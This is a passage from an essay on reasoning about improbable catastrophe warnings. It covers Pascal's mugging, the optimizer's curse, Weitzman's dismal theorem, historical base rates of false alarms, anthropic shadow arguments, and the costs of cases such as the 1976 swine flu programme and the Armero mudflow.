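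The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason for an exponent of at least 1, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. If one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others, only about one person in *N* can be in that position. A listener should start with a probability of about 1/*N* that she is that person. This starting probability alone prevents the mugger from gaining by naming a bigger number, and the listener's suspicion of strangers who demand money lowers it further.

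Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people reject claims that are probable enough to act on. Another forum post, *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging*, describes the extreme case, in which the odds against a claim are set at a googolplex to one (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). No evidence that a human could gather would change that credence, just as none would change a credence of zero.

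Losses that could happen on Earth are small enough to avoid this problem. If the claimed loss is 10⁹, the listener starts with a probability of about 1 in 32 trillion. Four independent observations, each a thousand times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false, would multiply the odds by a trillion and raise the probability to about 3%. Astronomers tracking an asteroid can provide evidence that strong, while the mugger offers only his word. The credibility argument can therefore justify ignoring the mugger, but the listener has to look at the evidence to tell a mugger from an astronomer.

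Friedman suggests in *Low Probability Gambles* that extravagant claims also deserve little weight because people can invent them for either side. Pascal's Wager, for example, leaves out a god who admits honest atheists to heaven and turns away people who believed only because it was a good bet. Barrett doubts that such possibilities always cancel exactly and calls the idea suspiciously convenient. They don't cancel on the volcanic island, where a smell of sulphur is evidence of an eruption and nobody has comparable evidence that leaving would cause one.

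Even honest estimates tend to be too high when people select them for being high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate will seem to be worth 0.85. With 1,000 options, the figure rises to about 3.2. Someone who hears 1,000 equally serious warnings and worries about the one with the highest estimate is therefore likely to be worrying about an error. Smith and Winkler recommend starting from what is typical of such cases and moving towards each estimate only as far as its reliability justifies.

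Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied similar reasoning in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Suppose the true effects of charities follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of *X* has a likely error as large as *X* itself. By Bayes' rule, the best guess at the true effect is *X*/(1 + *X*²). That gives 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and about 0.01 for an estimate of 100, so people should expect less from a larger claim with equally weak support.

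The result relies on the bell curve, which makes an effect of 100 practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Disasters vary far more than that. A house fire may kill one person, while the 1918 influenza killed tens of millions. Suppose instead that the bell curve applies to the *order of magnitude* of the harm, and that an estimate's error in orders of magnitude has the same spread. If a typical harm is 1, a claim of 100 shrinks to a median estimate of 10, and a claim of a million shrinks to 1,000. A listener who reasons this way discounts the larger claim much more heavily but still worries about it more. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to shrink alarming estimates, but whether they shrink to nothing depends on how common very large disasters are.

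### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a case in which probabilities fall too slowly for any of this to help. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much people today should give up to guarantee people in the future one extra unit of consumption.

1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. Economists often assume that if consumption falls to a fraction *c* of today's level, an extra unit becomes worth 1/*c*² times as much. People living on half as much would value it 4 times as highly, and people living on a hundredth as much would value it 10,000 times as highly.
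2. Nobody knows how far consumption might fall. Scientists have limited data on how much the planet will warm and what damage this will do, so they must also estimate how spread out the possibilities are. Allowing for doubt about the spread turns a bell curve into a distribution with fat tails.
3. Suppose consumption falls to e⁻ᵏ of today's level. The value of an extra unit is then e²ᵏ, which grows exponentially with *k*. The probability of so large a fall shrinks only like a power of *k*, such as 1/*k*⁴.
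4. The average value of the extra unit is the sum of value times probability over every possible *k*. Exponential growth always overtakes a power, so the terms grow without limit and the sum is infinite. People today should apparently give up everything they have to provide that one unit.

Without constants, value times probability is about 35 when *k* is 5 and about 49,000 when *k* is 10. With a bell curve, these figures would be about 0.08 and one ten-trillionth, so the tail could be ignored.

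Weitzman put a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, which makes the amount worth giving up finite, so he did not recommend giving up everything. He pointed out that this amount depends heavily on the limit, about which economists know very little. He concluded that standard cost-benefit studies of climate change look far more precise than they are.

William Nordhaus replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. The theorem holds only if the tails are fat enough and an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the average is finite. Nordhaus thought the assumption about value was unreasonable because it implies that societies should pay any amount to avoid the slightest chance of losing all consumption, and no society behaves that way. When he ran his own model of the climate and the economy with extreme settings,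 collapse occurred only if the climate was very sensitive, damages were very steep and governments failed to respond as the evidence came in.

His point about value seems right. When *k* is 10, people live on about a 22,000th of what they consume now, which nobody could survive. The infinite sum comes from imaginary people who are poorer still. In reality they would be dead, and the model has no good way to value their deaths. His point about governments is less reassuring here, because a government that dismissed every warning would not respond to the evidence.

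### Ignoring what matters most

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen offer a different kind of support for dismissing warnings in *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020). They accept that the far future may matter more than anything else and ordinary choices may affect it greatly. But people usually have no idea whether a given choice will make the future better or worse. Someone who tried to work it out before every decision would be paralysed, or would do little else.

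Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish which option is best from which way of deciding is sensible for a person with limited time and knowledge. A sensible way of deciding may ignore the far future, even if the far future matters most, because including it would take great effort and might add more error than information. This argument resembles the case for simple rules when data are scarce.

A dismisser can use this argument without denying that the stakes are huge or treating any probability as zero. But it applies only to people who have no idea whether acting would help or make matters worse, such as a shopkeeper who hears about some speculative danger. An engineer looking at cracks in a dam can tell which choice is more dangerous, and a government that can afford to send her can find out. A government that refused to investigate would remain clueless, but it could hardly use its ignorance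 as an excuse if an inspection was cheap.

### Whether extinction is an unbounded loss

If permanent destruction were an infinite loss, as Taleb and colleagues hold, any chance of extinction would make the expected loss infinite, so large and small risks of extinction would have the same expected loss. Extinction can instead be treated as a very large but finite loss. About eight billion people are alive. If each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, their deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $1 billion precaution that completely removes a threat of extinction is then worthwhile if the threat has more than a 1 in 80 million chance of coming true. If the chance is lower, someone who minimizes expected loss would decline the precaution without needing a special rule for small probabilities.

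A fixed loss also limits what a mugger can extract. Suppose he threatens to wipe out humanity, and his victim gives his claim the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal did. Averting the threat is worth at most $8 to her if she counts only people alive today. If she thinks extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, and values each as much as a present life, he can ask for about $10 million. If the future might contain infinitely many people, which Beckstead and Thomas think nobody can rule out, the loss might be infinite.

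None of this is needed to decide about larger risks. A 1 in 100 chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. It is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three, and even the volcano's yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 is ten times that threshold. The credibility argument may be a good reason to lower an estimate from one in ten to one in a hundred, but the lower figure already includes that discount, so the same argument can't justify discounting it again. A dismisser who compares a warning to Pascal's Wager, as some critics of warnings about AI do, has to show that the catastrophe's probability is minute.

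## How often catastrophe warnings have come true

People who think a catastrophe is improbable often cite the record of earlier warnings, but the base rate varies widely depending on which warnings they count. No prediction that the world would end on a particular date has come true so far, which gives a base rate of zero. But more than half of the warnings in public controversies over technology and health in the United States between 1948 and 1971 were true.

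Some classes of warnings are mostly false because of how people define them. *Health Scares*, a survey of research on public alarms, sorts them into seven types, including food, medical treatments and exotic diseases. It says that scares can grow out of legitimate concerns, but it distinguishes them by a gap between perceived and actual risk. Anyone who collects scares by that test will find that they were exaggerated. Lewis's list of famine, overpopulation and peak oil has a similar weakness, because it includes only panics he counts as wrong. A useful base rate requires choosing warnings without regard to how they turned out.

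### Thirty-one warnings about technology

Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) comes fairly close to measuring how often catastrophe warnings come true. Mazur took 31 cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who had selected them because they became public controversies. Mazur wanted old cases because a further generation of research had changed the verdict on many of them. He judged that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not, so someone who dismissed all 31 would have been right 42% of the time.

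Valid warnings usually differed from mistaken ones at the outset. Those that reached the news through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that sources or journalists promoted heavily were about as likely to be valid as those that received routine coverage.

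J. W. Anderson, who reviewed *True Warnings and False Alarms* for Resources, points out that Mazur's clues would have counted against one of the most important warnings of the period, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about DDT and other pesticides. Carson had some scientific training, but she wrote the book as a journalist and a citizen. It also appeared soon after two other alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

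The 58% figure is weak evidence about warnings of extinction. Most of Lawless's cases concerned harm to some people's health, which is a much less extraordinary claim than the end of civilisation. He also left out warnings that never caused a controversy, and many of those may have gone unnoticed because they were plainly wrong. With only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, even if the cases were a random selection of such controversies.

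### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have collected cases in which they think governments overreacted. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collected cases in which governments had ignored good warnings. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting on false warnings, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched more widely in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, and Hansen and Tickner presented the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the Agency's later volume.

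Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a handful of books, including Mazur's. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Ordering more research was not enough. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case, they looked for reviews by international scientific bodies, then for national reviews if there were none, and then for journal articles.

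| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner, for example, counted acid rain as a real risk, although two books had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests. They did so because an American government programme found in 1996 that sulphur and nitrogen had harmed some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, though most forests showed no known damage. A critic could reply that the damage was much smaller than people had feared.

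The four false alarms were the American swine flu programme of 1976, a warning label on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case the disease southern corn leaf blight came back. Not all of these were simple errors. The blight returned, as the US Department of Agriculture had expected, but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed. Saccharin does cause bladder cancer in rats, and when regulators required the label, nobody could have known that the mechanism responsible does not matter in people.

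Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced and should not stop governments from taking precautions where they are warranted. Louis Anthony Cox disputed the original study the same year in *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007). He calls testing precaution against its record an excellent idea, but thinks the study labelled risks "real" on weak grounds. For example, it treated statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as if they showed that one caused the other. It also treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Such criteria can make a nonexistent risk look real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms.

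Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases requires judgement and that other researchers might sort them differently, but they think the number of genuine false alarms in the literature would remain small. If Cox were right about half of the 28 "real" risks, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to at most 18, or about a fifth of the list. That would weaken their conclusion, but it would not show that the critics who compiled the allegations were right.

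The unsettled cases are a bigger source of doubt, because scientists can rarely show with confidence that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". With a standard this strict, a warning can remain unsettled for decades even if it was wrong from the start. Anderson describes the cranberry alarm as false, for example, while Hansen and Tickner consider the question unresolved.

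Their definition also excludes people who heed a false warning without waiting for a regulator. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but many British parents had already refused the vaccine for their children. Health agencies never restricted it, so the case appears in the table under "Nobody regulated it". It was still a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because parents acted on a false warning.

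Only 4 of the 88 published accusations of overreaction, or 4.5%, passed a strict test. This figure does not measure how often warnings are false, because the 88 cases are not a sample of all warnings, or even of those that regulators acted on. If regulators had acted on 4,000 warnings and only these four actions were needless, the share of needless actions would be 0.1%. If they had acted on 400 warnings and critics had noticed only a tenth of the needless actions, the share would be 10%.

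The Agency's list of neglected warnings also does not show that regulators miss real dangers more often than they act on false alarms, because the Agency went looking for such warnings and the list's length partly reflects that search. Hansen and Tickner, who say that false alarms are "few and far between" in comparison, offer a better reason to expect this imbalance. Regulators face lawsuits and heavy demands for proof before they can act, which makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. In signal detection terms, regulators have a high criterion. A small number of false alarms would then be evidence that regulators are cautious about acting, not that most warnings are true.

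### Warnings that prevent what they predict

If people heed a true warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may later look false. The better people are at heeding true warnings, therefore, the safer it will seem to ignore them. Suppose 10 of 100 warnings are true, and people heed 8 of those and prevent the harm each time. Only two disasters happen, so someone counting disasters would put the base rate at 2%. If she then persuaded everyone to dismiss the next 100 warnings, she should expect ten disasters.

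The warning about nitrites in bacon may be remembered as a false alarm because regulators and producers acted on it. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacterium that causes botulism, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of a monitoring programme starting, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the harmful chemicals. Two writers later called the affair one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times, but Hansen and Tickner think it looks more like good management of a risk.

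The ozone layer is a clearer case. Chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. A 1994 book nevertheless treated ozone depletion as a false alarm, which is why it is among the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk, and Mazur's publisher cites it as a hazard on which scientists now broadly agree. Scientists can agree without waiting for the predicted harm because they can measure how the gases affect ozone even if production stops.

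The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900, so people feared widespread failures in banks, power stations and other systems. Organisations spent years repairing their software, and the date passed with little trouble. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* describes a "happy outcome" that calmed people's anxiety about technology. That outcome doesn't show whether the repairs prevented a disaster or none was coming.

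Programmers could show that the fault was real by setting a computer's clock forward, but this test could not show that thousands of separate failures would have combined into a catastrophe, and the event itself could not be repeated. The most useful evidence would come from organisations that had done nothing. If their computers mostly kept working too, that would suggest that the warning exaggerated the danger, though some of them would have benefited from their suppliers' repairs.

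People who issue warnings can exploit this uncertainty by claiming to have prevented any disaster that did not happen. The claim is credible only when there is separate evidence of the danger, such as the chemistry of ozone, and somebody took a precaution that could have worked. If a preacher predicted that the world would end on a certain date whatever people did, precautions cannot explain why it did not end.

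### What a run of false warnings can show

Even when precautions played no part, a run of false warnings limits the base rate, the share of warnings that are true, less tightly than people might expect. If 1% of warnings are true, independently of one another, the chance of 300 false ones in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis when it gives what they observed less than a 5% chance, and by that standard 300 false warnings in a row are compatible with any base rate up to just under 1%. The limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of false warnings in a row. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 warnings are true would therefore take about 3,000 false ones in a row.

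The best estimate is below the upper limit. Someone who initially thought every base rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now give the next warning about a 1 in 300 chance of being true. But the limit matters for cheap precautions against large losses, where the threshold for acting may be only 0.1%. If exactly 0.1% of warnings were true, 300 in a row would still be false 74% of the time, so the run is weak evidence about whether to take such a precaution. It is much more informative about an expensive precaution with a threshold of 5%, because 300 false warnings are overwhelming evidence that the average warning has less than a 5% chance of being true.

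The calculation also assumes that the warnings are separate trials of the same kind. Ten dates announced by one prophet mainly test that prophet's method, and 300 newspaper articles about one famine forecast amount to a single trial. A run of false warnings is also weak evidence about a danger that works differently from the earlier ones. For example, 300 false predictions from astrologers are no evidence about whether an astronomer has correctly calculated an asteroid's path.

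### The record nobody could have seen

Some past extinction warnings were false, and others may have been true but prompted action that averted the danger. If everyone had ignored a true warning, nobody would be left to record it. The record would therefore contain no ignored true warnings, whether they were rare or common.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of natural disasters from the Earth's past will underestimate it, because they can only study a past that allowed them to exist. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe.

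Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcano eruption. In their example, the eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have an eruption, and the inhabitants of 50 of those would survive. The other 500 planets would have no eruption. Of the 550 planets with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their records. The true probability is 50%, 5.5 times as high.

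In general, the true probability exceeds the share of survivors who find a catastrophe in their past by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*.

If only 1 in 100 eruptions left survivors, the factor in the example would be 50.5. The factor grows without limit as survival becomes less likely. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record when the event would certainly have killed everyone.

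They think the problem affects estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very large solar flares. Independent evidence can reduce it. Astronomers know roughly how many stars and black holes there are near the Sun, so they can estimate the chance of a collision without relying on the fact that the Earth has never had one. There is less evidence of this kind for supervolcanoes, and the eruption of one, Toba in Sumatra, may have left only about 1,000 people alive 74,000 years ago.

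Ćirković and colleagues also examine a real dispute over whether particle accelerators might create a black hole, or set off a collapse of the vacuum that would destroy everything it reached. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies than accelerators reach for about 4.5 billion years, and both were still there. Ćirković and colleagues say that this should comfort nobody, because no one would have survived to observe the alternative. They accept another of Hut and Rees's points, that any accelerator would produce far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does. This shows that accelerators would add little to the natural risk, but it doesn't show that the natural risk is small.

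In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of a natural doomsday catastrophe without using the Earth's survival as evidence. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. This suggests, with 95% confidence, that such catastrophes occur on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years.

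Others accept the anthropic shadow and find it more worrying. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that allowing for it cuts the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which still leaves at least millions of years. But he also infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human action could trigger it.

### Thomas's case against the anthropic shadow

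Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it is a mistake to correct for the anthropic shadow at all. In his view, what people ought to believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. He defends this with a series of cases, each only slightly different from the one before.

1. Jacob wants to know how often a possibly biased coin lands heads. He flips it many times and gets heads on a tenth of the flips, so he should think that the chance of heads is about a tenth.
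2. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays quiet. If Jacob had not been watching the coin, the silence would suggest that there were few heads. But he has counted them. Once he knows the number, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin, and his estimate should stay the same.
3. Jill lives on Mars, where she is in no danger, and studies the record of eruptions on Earth. An eruption corresponds to heads, and one that kills everyone corresponds to a bark. She counts the eruptions and learns that none was fatal. Like Jacob, she should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency she observes.
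4. Jack lives on Earth and studies the same record. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption there and Jack could not. But they know the same facts about both planets, including that Jack and Jill both exist. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given that both exist, he was equally likely to be either of them whatever the chance of an eruption. His estimate should therefore match hers.

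Thomas says the figure of 5.5 is the answer to a different question. If Jack already knew that the chance of an eruption was one half, and that life had survived, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods. It does not follow that when he finds eruptions in 1 in 11 periods, he should infer a chance of one half, because that inference leaves out the evidence from survival itself.

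In a small example that separates the two effects, Jack has a record of 11 periods containing one eruption, and humanity survives one eruption in ten. He is comparing two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

| What Jack learns | Chance of eruption it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given that, there was one eruption | 1 in 2 | 3.9 to 1 |
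| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the real effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Someone who knows only that life survived should expect hardly any eruptions, so finding one should raise their estimate. But survival has already lowered the estimate by much more than this raises it. The final figure of 72 to 1 is the same as for a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips.

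Thomas gives the same reply about events that would certainly kill everyone. Jack will find none in his past and should conclude that the chance of one is close to zero. This will probably be an underestimate, because no chance can be below zero, but the same is true of the estimated chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The limit of 3/*n* applies to both.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

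A defender of the shadow can reply that Jack was bound to find that life had survived, so he cannot treat its survival as a discovery. Thomas compares two studies of diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food and notes that none of them has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence about the food, because he would have found such people even if the diet were bad for them. In the other, he picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, which is good evidence for their diet. Defenders of the shadow think humanity is like the centenarians in the first study. Thomas thinks neither study matches Jack's position exactly, so he works through the cases of the coin, the dog and the Martian.

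He expects people to dispute the step from the dog to the Martian, because a fatal eruption changes how many people exist and the dog's silence does not. Some philosophers think a person should reason as if she had started out knowing that she was someone, but not who. If she thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100, learning which one she is favours the smaller world by ten to one, because she had a 1 in 10 chance of being that person in the smaller world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger. This reasoning could lead Jill to think that eruptions are more common than the record suggests, since early extinction leaves fewer people.

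*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas, 2021) rejects this starting point and defends the principle that people should usually match their confidence to the chances they know. If Jacob knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, he should be 50% confident of heads, however many people will exist as a result. That seems right for coins, and it would be strange if ordinary statistics depended on the size of the future population. In any case, the population worry applies to Jill as much as to Jack. It may be a reason to expect more eruptions, but it has nothing to do with whether the observer could have seen a fatal one.

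The wider question remains open. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two competing rules. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence supports any hypothesis that made it more likely, so Jack may count his existence as evidence of a low risk. The assumption also favours theories in which the universe contains enormous numbers of people, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were a random member of a group of observers, and the answer can depend on which group she chooses. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes a similar dispute about the origin of life, over whether to treat life's existence as evidence or take it for granted.

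Thomas has the stronger argument about the shadow itself. Jack and Jill have the same records, and it is hard to see why they should disagree about volcanoes only because one of them was never in danger. For some risks, the choice of method also matters less than the dispute suggests. Thomas used ordinary statistics to calculate a minimum of 4.5 billion years for the average time between the cosmic disasters that Tegmark and Bostrom studied, which is less than twice their figure.

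If Thomas is right, a long record of survival is good evidence that natural extinction risks are low. He discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who took humanity to be about 200,000 years old. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that observers may need a long time to evolve, and so would always find a long safe period behind them, even if the risk were high. Thomas replies that if humans took 200,000 years to become observers, they still survived those 200,000 years, which is evidence of safety however they came to learn it.

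This record supports dismissing a warning about a supervolcano, but it gives no comparable support for dismissing warnings about new technologies. Humanity has had nuclear weapons only since 1945. By the same calculation as for the false warnings, 81 years of survival rule out a constant yearly extinction risk from nuclear weapons above about 3.6% at 95% confidence, but not a lower one.

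## What false alarms cost

A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast wastes a minute, but heeding other false warnings can injure people or use up money needed for other dangers. In the worst case, it could start a nuclear war. Most arguments for heeding improbable warnings assume that precautions are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent, which is not true of all precautions.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

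Of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined, they accepted four as real, including the American swine flu programme. In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new flu virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died, and blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters. Once they did, they could not have resumed production for months. President Gerald Ford agreed to the plan, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

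The pandemic never came, but 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counts 1,098 patients nationwide over four months, 532 of them recently vaccinated. According to *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, the vaccine made the syndrome 7.6 times as likely, adding about ten cases per million vaccinations. For 45 million people, that is roughly 450 extra cases. About a fifth of people with the syndrome still cannot walk after six months. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* reports 25 deaths.

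The federal health department spent over $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Hansen and Tickner estimate that compensation and legal costs came to about another $100 million.

The cost-loss rule gives a rough estimate of how likely a pandemic had to be to justify the programme. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Suppose vaccinating everyone would have halved losses on that scale. At the $135 million Ford asked for, and ignoring inflation, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. But if all 200 million Americans had taken the vaccine, with injuries and lawsuits at the same rate, the lawsuits would have added about $440 million and raised the threshold to about 30%.

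Counting only deaths gives a very different answer. A full programme would have killed about 110 people and, in a pandemic like that of 1968, saved 16,500, so it would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 0.7%. Both thresholds would be much lower for a pandemic as bad as 1918's.

One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have kept most of the protection without injuring anyone if no pandemic came. Sencer thought, with some reason, that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. But evidence against the alarm was growing. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously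 ill, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme after the vaccine trials and again just before the president pressed for the money, but went ahead both times.

The suspension also interrupted vaccination against ordinary flu. The incoming health secretary describes in his introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair* having to decide whether to release the withheld vaccine. He resumed vaccination for people at high risk in February 1977, and he dismissed Sencer.

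Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but they think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They are defending their own conduct, though the death figures support them better than you would expect from the public's memory of the vaccinations as a fiasco.

### Two volcanoes

In the summer of 1976, steam explosions and earthquakes at La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, led the authorities to evacuate more than 70,000 people. Many stayed away for three to six months. The major eruption that officials feared never happened. Haroun Tazieff, a volcanologist who had studied the volcano and looked at the evidence, had argued against the evacuation and proved right.

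Nine years later, Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia showed warning signs for months. In October 1985, geologists completed a map showing that mudflows from an eruption could reach the town of Armero, but nobody evacuated it. On 13 November the volcano erupted and melted part of its ice cap. A mudflow buried Armero more than two hours later, and over 20,000 of its roughly 29,000 inhabitants died. The volcanologist Barry Voight concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the economic or political costs of an early evacuation or a false alarm.

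Evacuating Armero would have caused a lot of hardship. Keeping everyone away for six months would have meant 14,500 years of displacement in total. But if each of the 20,000 victims lost 40 years of life, the mudflow took 800,000 years. Even if a year of displacement were as bad as a year of life lost, evacuation would have been justified whenever the chance of such a disaster was above about 2%. On these figures, the authorities could have ordered about 50 needless evacuations for each one that saved the town and still done more good than harm.

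A much less disruptive precaution was also available. The mud took more than two hours to arrive, so residents with a reliable alarm and a rehearsed route could have waited for an eruption and then walked to higher ground, losing a night's sleep if the alarm was false.

The main problem with ordering 50 long evacuations is that people might refuse to leave for the fifty-first. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, an American town where emergency sirens have repeatedly gone off for no reason. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and finds that nobody else is coming.

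### Whether people stop listening

Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely in tornado warnings, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning lead time. They estimated that where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher.

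That is a large effect, but casualty records don't show whether people ignored the sirens. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. They then compared the answers with the share of warnings in each person's county that had been false alarms over about three years. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, people had 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

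The false alarms may not have caused this. People did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. These ratings also did not predict what people did. Everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county, so the 804 answers cover at most 17 different levels of false alarms, and a few counties with unusual habits could produce the pattern. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

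Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys of just over 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Participants guessed that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false, when the true average was about 87%. The true rate did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action. Trainor and colleagues' results imply that moving from no false alarms to only false alarms would cut the odds of acting by about 86%. Lim and colleagues' published figures make a fall of much more than half unlikely over the same range, so the two studies conflict.

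Asked how they would behave after a false alarm, 58% of the participants said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess it. They mostly expected to feel relieved and grateful. These are predictions, and people may expect to behave better than they would. The participants were also not responding to a real warning after several recent false alarms.

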